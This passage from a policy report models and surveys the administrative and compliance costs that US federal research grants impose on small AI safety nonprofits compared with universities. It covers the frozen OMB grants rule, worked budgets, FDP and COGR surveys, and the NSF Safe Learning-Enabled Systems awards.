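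OMB does not expect the rule to have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small entities. It says the law requires it to count only direct effects, and that some small organisations would be affected only through the agencies that apply the rule. That may be legally sound, but a subrecipient still has to meet the new terms if its university passes them on.

### The freeze until 11 December 2026

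OMB wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Congress temporarily blocked it in a stopgap funding law. Section 157 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) bars OMB from issuing or finalising the rule, or "a substantially similar rule", through 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 on 8 August, the House passed it 370 to 48 on 1 September, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to Nonprofit Brief.

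The block will lapse unless Congress extends it. On 18 November the American Institute of Biological Sciences asked scientists, in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), to lobby for an extension. According to the campaign page, none of the proposed funding bills contains the necessary language, so Congress could fund the government and still let the block lapse. Even then, the rule would take effect only if OMB published a final version with a new date.

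Despite the freeze, agencies can still terminate existing awards under the clauses already in them, as Nonprofit Brief points out. Section 157 also does not suspend Executive Order 14332. If an agency put parts of the proposal into its own award terms, a court might have to decide whether those terms amounted to a "substantially similar rule".

An amendment could also bring an existing award under the new requirements, which OMB intended to cover awards that agencies amended after the rule took effect as well as new ones. If OMB finalises the rule in that form, NSF could add the new termination clause to a continuing grant when it pays the next yearly instalment. The group would then have to accept the clause or give up the rest of the project's funding.

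## A worked budget for a six-person group

Even an award that runs to its planned end costs a small group money. Public records don't show how much, so the figures here are estimates from a model of a hypothetical group.

The group is a nonprofit with six staff, a yearly budget of $1.5 million and no earlier federal award. It spends $1 million on costs included in the base for an overhead rate, $350,000 on shared costs, and $150,000 on equipment and other items outside the base. Its average overhead is therefore 35% of the base, as in the earlier examples.

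### The formula

The yearly gap is the money the group has to find from other funders to carry out a federal project:

gap = F + vD + H − rM

- F is the fixed compliance cost, which the group pays each year whatever the size of the award.
- D is the project's direct costs for the year, and v is the compliance cost that comes with each dollar of them, such as filing invoices and recording staff time.
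- H is the ordinary overhead the project causes, such as extra desks, insurance and payroll work.
- M is modified total direct costs, the part of D that carries overhead, and r is the indirect-cost rate. Together, rM is the overhead the agency pays.

The agency repays D in full, so D appears in the gap only through the compliance work it creates.

Each cost can go in only one term. Ordinary bookkeeping belongs in H, and the additional bookkeeping that federal rules require belongs in F or v. If the group charges administrative staff directly to the award, their hours move from F to D. The formula leaves out failed proposals and the wait for payment, which are covered later.

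### Prices and hours

Accountants and auditors earned a median of $40.23 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 13-2011.00*. Benefits make up 30% of what private employers pay for labour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Dividing the wage by 0.7 gives a full cost of about $57 an hour. For the director and researchers, the model uses an assumed rate of $100 an hour, equal to $180,000 a year, including benefits, for 1,800 working hours.

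The General Services Administration, which runs SAM.gov, estimates that a registration takes 2.5 hours. NSF estimates 6.6 hours for an annual project report, according to PRIA's *NSF Asks*, a web summary of an NSF notice. That summary also gives a total of 30,000 hours for 120,000 reports, or 15 minutes each, so one of its numbers must be wrong. This budget uses the higher figure, 6.6 hours.

| Fixed cost | Hours or price | Cost per year | Basis |
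|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up ledgers and written policies | 150 accountant hours, 60 director hours and $6,000 of legal help, spread over three years | $6,850 | Assumed |
| Monthly checks of the federal accounts | 120 accountant hours | $6,840 | Assumed hours, official wage |
| Approvals and keeping up with the rules | 36 director hours | $3,600 | Assumed |
| Legal help after the setup | 5 hours at $400 | $2,000 | Assumed |
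| Timekeeping software | $100 a month | $1,200 | Assumed |
| Annual project report | 6.6 researcher hours | $660 | Government hours |
| SAM.gov registration | 2.5 accountant hours | $140 | Government hours and wage |
| Total (F) | | About $21,300 | |

Only $800 of this total is based on government estimates of hours. The rest depends on how long a bookkeeper and a director take to do work that no agency has timed. About $6,300 of it is staff time the group already pays for, so the group loses time for research or fundraising.

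The value of v is based on an assumed 12 hours of accountant time and 12 hours of researcher time a year for each $100,000 of direct costs. That time costs $1,884, or roughly 2% of direct costs.

H is harder to estimate. Some of the group's shared costs, such as its tax return, would be the same without the federal project, so charging the project the full 35% would be too much. The model sets H at 25% of M, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

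### The price of crossing the audit threshold

A group that spends $1 million of federal money in a year also has to buy a single audit, which typically costs at least $10,000, according to the accounting firm Wipfli's *What is a single audit and when do you trigger one?* Wipfli quoted Sauk Valley Community College, a public college in Illinois, $47,000 for its ordinary audit, $12,000 for the single audit and $6,000 for each additional major programme, according to the college's *Appointment of College Auditor for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

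A single audit includes an opinion on the organisation's accounts, so the budget must cover an ordinary audit as well as the federal part. California requires certain charities to have a yearly audit once their revenue reaches $2 million, according to VComply's *Which State Require Non Profit Audits*, so a group with $1.5 million may never have had one. The budget assumes $25,000 for the ordinary audit, because the group is much smaller than a college, and uses the college's figure of $12,000 for the federal part.

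The audit also takes staff time. The General Services Administration's *Submission for OMB Review; Federal Audit Clearinghouse (FAC)* (2026) estimates that a small organisation needs 21 hours to complete the filing form, which would cost about $1,200. Gathering documents and answering questions would cost another $6,560, assuming 80 accountant hours and 20 director hours. With staff time included, the audit adds about $44,800 to F.

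If the group's donors already require a yearly audit, the award doesn't cause the first $25,000 and the addition falls to $19,800.

### Three awards

The table shows one year of three awards, all at the flat 15% rate. M is about 85% of direct costs in each.

| | Small | Medium | Above the audit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs (D) | $200,000 | $650,000 | $900,000 |
| Part that carries overhead (M) | $170,000 | $550,000 | $765,000 |
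| Fixed compliance cost (F) | $21,300 | $21,300 | $66,100 |
| Compliance cost that grows with spending (vD) | $4,000 | $13,000 | $18,000 |
| Ordinary overhead (H) | $42,500 | $137,500 | $191,250 |
| Overhead the agency pays (rM) | $25,500 | $82,500 | $114,750 |
| **Gap** | **$42,300** | **$89,300** | **$160,600** |
| Total award | $225,500 | $732,500 | $1,014,750 |
| Gap as a share of the award | 18.8% | 12.2% | 15.8% |

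Unpaid ordinary overhead (H − rM) is about 7.5% of every award. The differences between the three awards come from compliance costs, which are 11.2% of the small award, 4.7% of the medium one and 8.3% of the largest. The group loses more to compliance than to unpaid overhead below about $328,000 of direct costs a year, and more to overhead from there up to the audit threshold.

The gap is larger than average in the first year because the group pays all $20,550 of setup costs at the start. On the small award, the first-year gap would be about $56,000, or a quarter of that year's money. If the agency ended the award after a year, the group could not spread the setup costs over later years.

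The largest award is $14,750 over the audit threshold, and crossing that threshold costs the group $44,800. In the model, any total between $1 million and about $1,057,000 leaves less for research than a total just under $1 million does.

A group that had budgeted for the audit and didn't treat it as overhead could charge the federal share of the fee directly to its awards. Federal money would be about two-thirds of its budget, so it could recover about $25,000 of the $37,000 fee.

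### The same awards at a university

Now suppose a university spends $300 million a year on the direct costs of federal projects and $3 million on fixed compliance costs, including its single audit. The fixed costs come to one cent per dollar of direct costs. The university also pays the same 2% for compliance work that grows with spending, and its researcher writes the same annual report.

| Direct costs | Compliance cost at the small group | Compliance cost at the university |
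|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $25,300 | $6,660 |
| $650,000 | $34,300 | $20,160 |
| $900,000 | $84,100 | $27,660 |

If the university's negotiated rate matches its ordinary overhead, its gap is at most the figure in the last column, or a little over 2% of its award. A university already at the 26% cap on administrative costs would have this maximum gap. The gap would be close to zero for a university below the cap, because it could recover much of its compliance cost through its rate.

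The university's advantage on small awards is fairly secure. Even if its fixed compliance cost were $9 million instead of $3 million, it would spend only $10,660 on the smallest award, less than half of what the group spends. But its cost on the medium award would rise to $33,160, almost the same as the group's. A large institution with an expensive bureaucracy may therefore have little advantage in compliance cost on a $650,000 project, and its overhead rate would still be far higher.

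Audit prices support the idea that these costs grow more slowly than the organisation does. The college's second major programme would cost half as much to audit as its first. The General Services Administration allows large organisations 100 hours for the audit form, less than five times what it allows small ones, even though large organisations can spend hundreds of times more federal money.

### Waiting for payment and failed proposals

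If the agency takes an average of 45 days to reimburse the group's spending, the medium award ties up about $90,000, or three weeks of the group's total spending. Borrowing that sum at 8% would cost $7,200 a year. On the same assumptions, interest would be $2,200 a year for the small award and $10,000 for the largest. The interest is about 1% of each award, but a group with neither the $90,000 nor a bank willing to lend it couldn't run the project.

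Failed proposals cost more. The National Science Foundation (NSF) estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours, which would cost the group $12,000 at $100 an hour. The yearly totals in NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) imply a success rate of roughly 19%, so the group would need just over five attempts on average for each award. Those attempts would cost about $62,200, or $20,700 a year over a three-year award, which is nearly as much as F.

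| | Small | Medium | Above the audit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from the formula | $42,300 | $89,300 | $160,600 |
| Waiting for payment | $2,200 | $7,200 | $10,000 |
| Proposals, including failed ones | $20,700 | $20,700 | $20,700 |
| Total | $65,200 | $117,200 | $191,300 |
| Share of the award | 28.9% | 16.0% | 18.9% |

These proposal costs assume that one award supplies all the money. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call paid its larger projects at most $375,000 a year, so the group would need two such awards to reach the medium case and three to pass $1 million. Its proposal costs would grow accordingly.

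The success rate covers every field NSF funds, so a call for AI safety research could be easier or harder to win. If the group won half of its proposals, the yearly cost would fall to $8,000. If it won one in ten, the cost would rise to $40,000, more than it would plausibly spend on timesheets and ledgers. Professors also have to write proposals and lose most of them, so this cost gives universities less of an advantage than the fixed compliance cost does. A university's grants office can handle some of the budget and forms, but a researcher still has to write the research plan.

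### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out waiting and proposals.

| Change | Gap with $200,000 of direct costs | Gap with $650,000 of direct costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $42,300 | $89,300 |
| Ordinary overhead of 15% or 35% instead of 25% | $25,300 to $59,300 | $34,300 to $144,300 |
| Fixed compliance cost halved or doubled | $31,650 to $63,600 | $78,650 to $110,600 |
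| Growing compliance cost of 1% or 4% instead of 2% | $40,300 to $46,300 | $82,800 to $102,300 |
| Indirect-cost rate of 35% or 10% instead of 15% | $8,300 to $50,800 | −$20,700 to $116,800 |

For the medium award, overhead and the indirect cost rate matter much more than compliance. A negotiated rate of 35% would leave the group better off financially, because the agency would help pay for rent and administration the group already had. To get that rate, the group would have to prepare a rate proposal every year, which would raise F. For the small award, doubling F costs the group slightly more than raising the overhead to 35%.

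A lot therefore depends on whether the award pays for new work. Suppose the group uses the small award to pay researchers it already employs, so H is zero. The agency's $25,500 of overhead then just covers the $25,300 of compliance costs. With the medium award, the group would have $48,200 left over. It would lose this advantage if it spent the freed donor money on hiring more people, since they would need desks and insurance too.

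The accountant's wage has the best evidence behind it but a fairly small effect on F. An accountant at the 75th percentile earns $52.80 an hour, and paying that wage would add about $3,100. Hiring an outside firm at an assumed $150 an hour would add about $16,000. A group with a capable bookkeeper on staff could therefore have a much smaller gap than one that buys the same hours from a consultant.

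OMB's blocked rewrite of the grant rules would require the group to write a reason for each payment request. At an hour each for 12 requests a year, this would add only about $700 to the budget. The wider power to end awards would matter more, because it would make the group less likely to recover its setup costs.

### When a federal award beats a smaller private grant

After compliance, unpaid overhead, waiting and proposals, a federal award leaves the group with about 88.4% of the award's direct costs, minus $42,000 a year (F plus the cost of proposals). The group breaks even at a total award of about $54,000 a year, and a smaller award would cost it more than the award contributed to research.

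For a private grant, the model assumes that the foundation pays the project's ordinary overhead in full and that applying and reporting cost $5,000 a year. The table shows how large a federal award must be to leave the same amount for research.

| Research the private grant pays for, per year | Total private grant | Federal award that leaves as much |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $61,000 | $111,000 |
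| $100,000 | $121,000 | $175,000 |
| $200,000 | $243,000 | $302,000 |
| $500,000 | $606,000 | $685,000 |

A group's first federal award has to be about $50,000 to $80,000 a year larger than a foundation grant to be the better choice. This nearly doubles the required size of a small grant but adds only 13% to a large one. If a foundation offered $121,000 a year and an NSF call paid at most $150,000, the group would be better off with the foundation's money. If the NSF call paid $267,000 a year, the limit for the smaller Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects, the federal award would be clearly better.

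Termination risk raises the break-even point slightly. Covering the average loss of $3,750 a year from the earlier invented example would add about $5,000 to the federal award the group needs. A group with thin reserves would reasonably want a larger margin.

The comparison also changes once the group has done part of the work. A group that already holds an NSF offer can't get its proposal hours back, so it makes sense to accept an award above about $27,000 a year if the group has no better use for its staff. A group that already runs one federal award has its ledgers and policies in place, so a second award needs to exceed a $121,000 private grant by only about $27,000 a year, half the margin the first one needed.

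## Surveys and cost studies of administrative burden

Most of the hours in the worked budget are assumptions. The available data come mainly from universities, where researchers have estimated how much paperwork they do and administrators have estimated the cost of particular rules.

### How researchers spend their time

University associations often cite the finding that administration takes up more than 40% of the time researchers spend on federal research projects. It comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of federal agencies and research institutions that works to reduce grant paperwork. The FDP surveyed 6,295 researchers in 2005 and repeated the survey in 2012.

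For the 2012 round, as Schneider, Ness and colleagues report in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (2014), FDP invited 53,428 lead researchers at 111 institutions. It got usable answers from 13,453, about a quarter. They estimated how they had divided their time on federally funded research during the 2010–11 academic year:

| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Active research, including reading and writing papers | 57.7% |
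| Writing proposals and budgets | 15.4% |
| Purchasing, budgets, staff management and compliance during the award | 13.6% |
| Progress and final reports | 7.6% |
| Approvals, protocols and security plans before the award | 5.7% |

Everything except active research adds up to 42%. Proposal writing is the largest part, and a foundation would usually want a proposal too. Without proposals, the share falls to 27%, which still includes work that a grant from any funder would create, such as buying supplies and managing staff.

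Schneider and colleagues accept that proposals and reports may contribute to the research itself, but include both because they are compulsory and take time away from active research. This fairly measures the total time federal funding takes, but overstates the time taken by the grant rules. FDP asked for this breakdown only for federal projects, so nobody can tell from the survey how much less time a private grant would take.

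Rules on animal experiments and laboratory safety take up a lot of time in biology but rarely affect AI research. Even without such rules, administration took 40% of research time for the 27% of respondents who dealt with little beyond finances, staff and time records. Researchers with NSF grants were among the least burdened, but they still spent 12.1% of their time on administration during the award and 6.9% on reports.

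The survey's figure for time spent on reports is much higher than NSF's estimate. If a lead researcher spends half of an 1,800-hour year on federal projects, 6.9% of that time is about 62 hours. NSF estimates 6.6 hours per annual report, or about 20 hours for three, and most respondents had three grants or fewer. The worked budget uses NSF's figure, so it may understate the cost of reporting by $1,400 to $5,500 a year.

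FDP ran a third round in 2018. Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* cites an FDP survey of more than 11,000 researchers that again put the share above 40%.

### Whether the estimates are reliable

The 2012 respondents had to recall a year that had ended at least six months earlier, and their answers give some reasons for doubt.

Respondents estimated that active research took 57.7% of the time in both 2005 and 2012. Schneider and colleagues had expected administration to take a larger share in 2012 because agencies had added rules, and most respondents agreed that their administrative workload had grown over the previous five or six years. Research and administration may have grown together, or researchers may just have a lasting impression that paperwork takes a bit less than half of their time.

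The hours do not fit the percentages well either. On average, respondents spent half of their working time on research and 73% of that on federal projects. If 42% of this federal research time was administrative, administration took about 15% of a 55-hour week, or roughly eight hours. Respondents thought that good administrative help would save 27% of their administrative time, or a little over two hours a week, but the survey's own conversion gives a median saving of just over five hours. Multiplying averages and medians gives only approximate results, and some respondents may have had other duties in mind, but the mismatch is large enough to treat all these figures as rough.

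The low response rate could bias the result in either direction. Researchers who resent paperwork had more reason to answer a survey about it, while those with the most paperwork may not have had time.

People also tend to leave out details when they repeat the 42% figure. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* in September 2025. The report attributes more than 40% of research time to "administrative and regulatory matters" and does not mention that the figure includes proposal writing. When the committee behind the report asked scientists about their own experience, one cited the published 40% estimate.

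### What compliance costs universities

*The Cost of Federal Regulatory Compliance in Higher Education* (2015), a study led by Vanderbilt University, estimated what 13 institutions spent complying with all the federal rules that affected them in the 2013–14 financial year. Compliance cost them 3% to 11% of their operating spending. According to Hackett, in *Study Regulatory Compliance Costs Higher Ed 27B Per Year*, the cost extrapolated to all of US higher education was $27 billion a year, including $10 billion for research.

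Vanderbilt University (2015) put its own compliance and accreditation costs at about $146 million, or 11% of its spending outside its hospital, which was at the top of the range. Research accounted for $117 million of that total. The consultancy BCG produced the figures from surveys, interviews and institutional data. The Hechinger Report's *The 150 Million Question* found it unclear what the $117 million in research costs was for.

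How a study defines compliance matters because a university would do some of this work without a federal rule. A chemistry department, for example, would presumably train people to handle dangerous chemicals anyway. Universities also have a reason to define compliance broadly, since a high cost estimate helps them argue for fewer rules. Vanderbilt and Washington University in St. Louis began updating the study in 2025, partly to strengthen their position in policy discussions, according to WashU's *Forthcoming Federal Regulatory Cost Summary* (2025).

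Estimates for a single rule are easier to interpret. COGR, an association of more than 230 research universities and affiliated institutions, asked its members what it cost to comply with federal rules on disclosing researchers' outside funding and appointments. Its report, *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022), uses figures that 26 institutions volunteered for new staff, existing employees' time, software and training. Some of the costs were forecasts, and some were one-time investments.

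The 22 larger institutions, each with at least $100 million a year in federal research spending, expected to spend an average of $444,008 in the first year. A few high estimates raised that average, and the median was about $269,000. The four smaller institutions averaged $100,202. The National Academies present the $444,008 average as an estimate by 116 institutions, but only 22 supplied figures, and COGR applied their average to all 116 institutions of that size.

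According to the preliminary results of COGR's *Transition Impact Survey, Phase II*, 97% of the universities that responded had received requests for more information about a payment since 20 January 2025. An agency had paused, rejected or failed to reimburse a payment to 79% of them because it considered the justification inadequate. Such a pause could last much longer than the 45 days that the worked budget allows for payment.

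### Cost per research dollar

If compliance costs are largely fixed, they should take a larger share of a smaller institution's research money. COGR's estimates mostly fit that pattern:

| Rule | Larger institutions | Smaller institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Research-security disclosure, first year | $444,008 | $100,202 |
| The same cost per $1,000 of federal research | $0.98 | $2.78 |
| NIH data-sharing policy, per year | Nearly $1.4 million | Just over $1 million |

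In the research-security survey, the larger institutions had nearly 13 times as much federal research money as the smaller ones but spent about four times as much complying with the rule. Three of the four smaller institutions had hired or planned to hire staff for the work. Only one of the four reported software costs, so the others may have done more of the work by hand. COGR warns that four institutions are too few for firm conclusions.

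The fixed cost of data sharing appears to be even larger, but the figures are forecasts. COGR (2023) surveyed 34 institutions in the autumn of 2022, before the data-sharing policy took effect, and the institutions may have overestimated the work.

Overhead figures also suggest that smaller institutions have proportionally higher costs, though the comparison is rough. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) put actual overhead at 76% for institutions with less than $50 million in federal grants. The negotiated rates that Azoulay, Gross and Sampat studied averaged 58%. But universities' negotiated rates exclude administrative costs above the 26% cap, so some of the difference is unrelated to size.

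The FDP survey found a similar pattern in researchers' time. Those with less than $100,000 in federal awards spent 11.0% of their research time on administration during the award, compared with 25.3% for those with more than $3 million. The second group had at least 30 times as much funding but spent a little over twice the share of its time on administration, so administrative time per dollar seems to fall steeply as a researcher's funding grows. This comparison is probably more reliable than the 42% total because recall errors are likely to affect both groups.

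These ratios don't extend directly to a six-person group. The smaller institutions in the research-security survey had at least $15 million a year in federal research money, more than 50 times what an $800,000 award over three years would bring in each year. If the disclosure rules also cost the group $100,202, they would take over a third of its yearly award. That is implausible for a group that has to collect forms from three or four researchers. A university's minimum cost reflects its size, and a very small organisation can do the same task with a spreadsheet and a few emails.

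A grants office also takes over only part of the administrative work. The FDP respondents worked at institutions that already managed federal awards, and they estimated that better help would reduce administration from 42% of their research time to about 31%. If they were right, researchers would still do most of that work even at a well-staffed university.

Universities create some of the administrative work themselves. The National Academies describe institutions that interpret federal rules as strictly as possible because they fear violating them, or that add policies of their own. In the 2012 survey, more than a third of the comments about frustrations concerned the roles of institutions and agencies. A small group has no internal committees to satisfy, but someone in it has to know the rules well enough to tell what is optional.

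### A very small nonprofit with federal grants

The astronomer Travis Metcalfe founded a nonprofit, White Dwarf Research Corporation, as a graduate student but avoided running federal grants through it for years. Metcalfe explains in *Ditching high overhead and running your own research institute* that the administrative hurdles were intimidating, especially negotiating an overhead rate. Metcalfe worked instead at a larger institute that administered the grants and charged overhead.

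This changed because the flat overhead rate, then 10%, made negotiation unnecessary, and because Metcalfe began running private money through the nonprofit in 2015. Metcalfe learned to process payroll, deposit taxes and set up a retirement plan, which took less time than satisfying the larger institute's bureaucracy. The nonprofit began submitting federal proposals in 2019 and won a NASA grant and a subcontract the following year.

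The work turned out to be light. The nonprofit requests reimbursement through a government website after each payroll and files periodic financial reports. Metcalfe compares the process to online banking or selling on eBay, and would have made the move years earlier "if I had known how easy it was".

This case is good evidence that compliance is not always too expensive for a tiny organisation. It also supports the claim that administrative burden deters applicants, because a qualified researcher put off applying for years over the expected paperwork. The obstacle was partly a real burden, which the flat rate removed, and partly a mistaken belief about the cost, which a clear guide or a conversation with another small recipient might have corrected.

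Metcalfe also had advantages that a new AI safety group may lack, including years of experience as a lead researcher on federal grants and about five years of running a payroll before the first federal award. The nonprofit avoided much of the red tape by spending its federal budget mainly on salaries and paying for equipment and travel with other money. An AI safety group could do the same by charging researchers' salaries to the grant, if it found a donor willing to pay for cloud computing.

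The grant came from NASA, so the case doesn't show how NSF would have judged such a small organisation's financial controls. It also doesn't show what happens above the single-audit threshold. The case is a success story, and someone who gave up halfway through an application would be less likely to write a guide.

### Applicants that the surveys miss

Surveys of federal grant holders could not have counted White Dwarf as a deterred applicant during the years when Metcalfe held back from applying. FDP invited only researchers who already led a federal project at one of its member institutions. Its survey also excluded federal money received through another organisation, so it would miss a small group working as a university's subrecipient.

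FDP's respondents included 377 people at nine independent research institutes. They reported the lowest share of time on administration during the award, 11.4%, compared with 19.3% at colleges without doctoral programmes. The institutes averaged about 42 respondents each, so they are a poor guide to whether a nonprofit with four researchers would also have a lighter burden.

The survey also offers a little evidence on whether administrative burden deters applicants. Only a quarter of respondents said they were less likely to submit federal proposals than in the past, despite the time they reported losing. Most had few obvious alternatives, since federal money paid for 73% of their research time on average. Groups with private donors might answer differently.

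The National Academies report that a lack of staff and expertise sometimes keeps smaller institutions from research they are well qualified to do. COGR warns that disclosure costs may be an insurmountable barrier for universities that are just starting to build research programs. Both are informed judgements, but neither includes a count of the institutions kept out. To get one, a researcher would have to list the groups working on a topic, including those without federal money, and ask each whether it had considered a particular funding call and why it did or didn't apply.

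### Attempts to reduce the burden

Simpler rules can free time for research. In the 1990s, the FDP asked more than 2,500 faculty members about a change that gave universities more flexibility in managing grants. By their own estimates, the change had saved them significant time, and about two-thirds of that time went directly into research. Some expected other administrative duties to take up the time saved.

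Later reform has been slow. In 2016 the National Academies proposed 40 actions to reduce the burden of research rules, but agencies adopted only a few. One of those few, a requirement that studies at several institutions use a single ethics board, created new difficulties. Congress also ordered OMB to set up a Research Policy Board to coordinate the rules, but OMB never did, and the authority expired in 2021.

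Agencies have kept adding requirements. The Regulatory Review's *Research Regulatory Burden Redux* (2025), by a member of the 2016 committee, cites COGR's finding that 62% of the regulations issued since 1991 date from the last decade. The number of regulations is a poor measure of hours of work, since one long rule can take more time than ten short ones.

The 2025 report presents 53 options, with arguments for and against each. The committee had four months and chose not to make recommendations. The report's three main principles are that agencies should agree on common requirements, match the strictness of a rule to the risk, and use technology to simplify compliance.

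Matching rules to risk would probably help small groups most. The National Academies suggest that agencies tolerate minor discrepancies in small financial transactions. Under such a rule, auditors might not have asked ARCUS, seven years later, to justify how it had divided its software bills. Requirements shared across agencies would help less at first, because a group with one award deals with only one agency, but they would matter more when the group applied to a second.

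The committee also suggests using AI to help prepare applications and financial reports. All three FDP surveys predate today's AI systems, so their figures may overstate how long this work takes now. AI can speed up tasks such as drafting a purchasing policy or checking a budget against the rules, and AI researchers should be well placed to use it. The director would still have to check the result before certifying it.

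The National Academies note a few simplifications already in place, including simpler peer review at NIH and the shared research-security training. They also credit OMB with raising the single-audit threshold in 2024, although they give the new figure as $750,000 instead of $1 million.

Since then, the White House has mostly asked for ideas and plans. Its science office requested suggestions in November 2025, and COGR's *Comment Letter to OSTP RFI Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025) was one reply. According to FASEB, a 2026 White House memo told the largest science agencies to evaluate how they fund research and submit plans by about mid-October.

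The main disagreement is whether agencies can carry out the reforms while they lose staff. In *Simplify Research Regulations*, Leshner, who chaired the 2025 committee, and Helman want the government to put researchers' ability to do science ahead of each agency's own habits. A reply in *Downsizing vs. Streamlining* (Issues in Science and Technology) points out that the reforms need expert staff with the authority to simplify procedures. The committee acknowledges that many of its options would take time and money to set up.

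Agencies could test simpler procedures through the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP) before adopting them everywhere. The National Academies note that smaller institutions may lack the resources to take part, which would skew the results toward well-funded universities. Agencies could then adopt a procedure that works well for large grants offices and apply it to groups that have no grants office.

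## Who has received federal awards for AI safety research

Two recent federal programmes funded the kind of research that small AI safety groups do. NSF let such groups apply to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and the first winners were all universities or their affiliates, though award records do not include groups that never applied. In AI Forge, which NSF runs with the defence research agency DARPA, only universities and military academies can lead a project.

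### Where federal research money usually goes

An all-university list of winners is less surprising at NSF than it would be at DARPA. The table shows how agencies divided their research money in fiscal year 2025, with shares calculated from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Preliminary federal obligations for research, by agency and performer*.

| Agency | Universities | Businesses | Nonprofits | The government itself |
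|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 79.3% | 9.7% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| DARPA | 23.1% | 58.8% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| NIST | 4.4% | 3.3% | 0.8% | 88.8% |
| NIH | 58.3% | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| All agencies | 41.1% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 22.7% |

Most of the remainder went to federally funded research centres, which include the national laboratories.

The 9.1% that goes to nonprofits is mainly medical funding, since 71% of it comes from NIH. Nonprofits receive about 5% of the funding from all other agencies combined, close to their share at NSF and DARPA.

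The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the government's centre for AI standards, but it spends almost nine-tenths of its research money in-house. Nonprofits across all fields received a total of $6.4 million from it in 2025, which leaves little for AI safety, even if the paperwork is light.

The university share at NSF has barely changed in eight years. It was 78% in 2017, according to NSF's *Funding and Support Descriptions*, although that figure also covers education programmes. The flat overhead rate rose to 15% at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, but one year of preliminary figures is not enough to show whether the increase attracted more nonprofits.

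In 2024, the top 25 of the 1,028 nonprofits with federal research funding received 57.6% of the money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *In FY 2024, Federal Science and Engineering Support for Higher Education Declined*. Among universities, the top 25 of 1,125 received 41.1%. The 928 nonprofits outside the top 100 received a little under $2 million each on average, about seven times the annual value of a three-year, $800,000 award.

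The center attributes the concentration among universities to their "existing capacity" for winning traditional research funding. This explanation is plausible, but the center doesn't test it, and "capacity" could mean laboratories and well-known professors as easily as a grants office.

The same data suggest that administration is not the main obstacle, at least for universities. The 1,025 universities outside the top 100 received 19.1% of the research money but 41.4% of the money for fellowships and training grants. Both kinds of award require universities to register, keep accounts and file reports, so weak administration should have held down both shares. This evidence is not conclusive, because agencies often use training grants to help smaller institutions build up their research.

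A proper test would follow similar organisations before and after some of them hired grants staff, and count their proposals and awards. If an organisation submitted more proposals after hiring, the work of applying had probably held it back. If it submitted the same number but won more of them, the new staff had probably improved its bids or made the agency more confident in it.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

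Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is the better of the two programmes for studying compliance costs, because nonprofit research laboratories could apply on the same terms as universities. Since companies could not apply, the programme provides no evidence on whether the rules favour commercial contractors.

NSF planned to spend $10 million on about nine awards from each of two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. It then announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. NSF listed these recipients:

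| Subject | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Detecting unusual data in deployed systems | Wisconsin–Madison |
| Monitoring self-driving cars and home robots | Princeton |
| Power systems in rare or unexpected events | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley |
| Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State |
| Reinforcement learning under mathematical safety constraints | Pennsylvania |
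| Safeguards for generative AI | Harvard |
| Autonomous systems that meet unknown obstacles | Illinois Urbana-Champaign, South Carolina |
| Safe data collection in unknown environments | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley |
| Stress tests for self-driving software | Virginia |
| Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta University Research Institute |
| Checking and constraining AI-generated sequences | UCLA, Illinois Urbana-Champaign |

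Six of the projects had more than one recipient, and every partner was a university or a university's research affiliate. No small group was therefore named as a leader or partner, though the list would not show one that worked under a university's award. The announcement covers only about half of the programme's planned awards and does not include the number or type of applicants.

Eleven awards are also too few to suggest that AI safety nonprofits did worse than nonprofits usually do at NSF. If each award had a 4.5% chance of going to a nonprofit, matching nonprofits' share of NSF's research money, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 11 did. That probability would fall below 5% only after about 65 awards in a row without a nonprofit. However, compliance costs may already have lowered the 4.5% share, so a result consistent with it doesn't show that the grant rules have no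 effect.

Universities employ far more AI researchers than small nonprofits do, so they would probably have won most of the NSF awards even if applying and complying had cost nothing. NSF set no limit on proposals from one organisation but allowed each researcher to take part in only one per deadline. A department with 20 suitable professors could submit up to 20 proposals, while a group with four researchers could submit four at most, and more realistically one. Pennsylvania, Berkeley and Illinois each had a part in two winning projects.

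NSF's description of the programme included several subjects that alignment researchers study, such as systems that competently pursue unintended objectives and methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic. But every proposal also had to define end-to-end safety precisely for a system and include techniques for establishing how far the system achieved it. The larger projects had to experiment on an actual system. These requirements suit engineers who work on robots and power grids, and at least five of the 11 winning projects concern physical or autonomous systems. Only two clearly focus on generative AI. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out groups that specialise in attacking AI models to find their weaknesses.

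The winning projects are imperfect evidence of which research suited the programme, because they reflect the reviewers' choices as well as the applicants' interests. Even so, a group that studied how language models form goals had good reason to think the programme was meant for other groups.

**Overhead.** NSF put no special limit on indirect costs, so universities could charge their full negotiated rates within the maximum award. Small groups faced worse terms than they would now, because the flat rate was still 10% at both deadlines. The group in the earlier example would have recovered little more than a quarter of its shared costs, which could well have deterred a group with no donor to cover the rest. However, NSF barred applicants from promising their own money towards a project, so a rich university could not outbid a small group by offering to share the cost.

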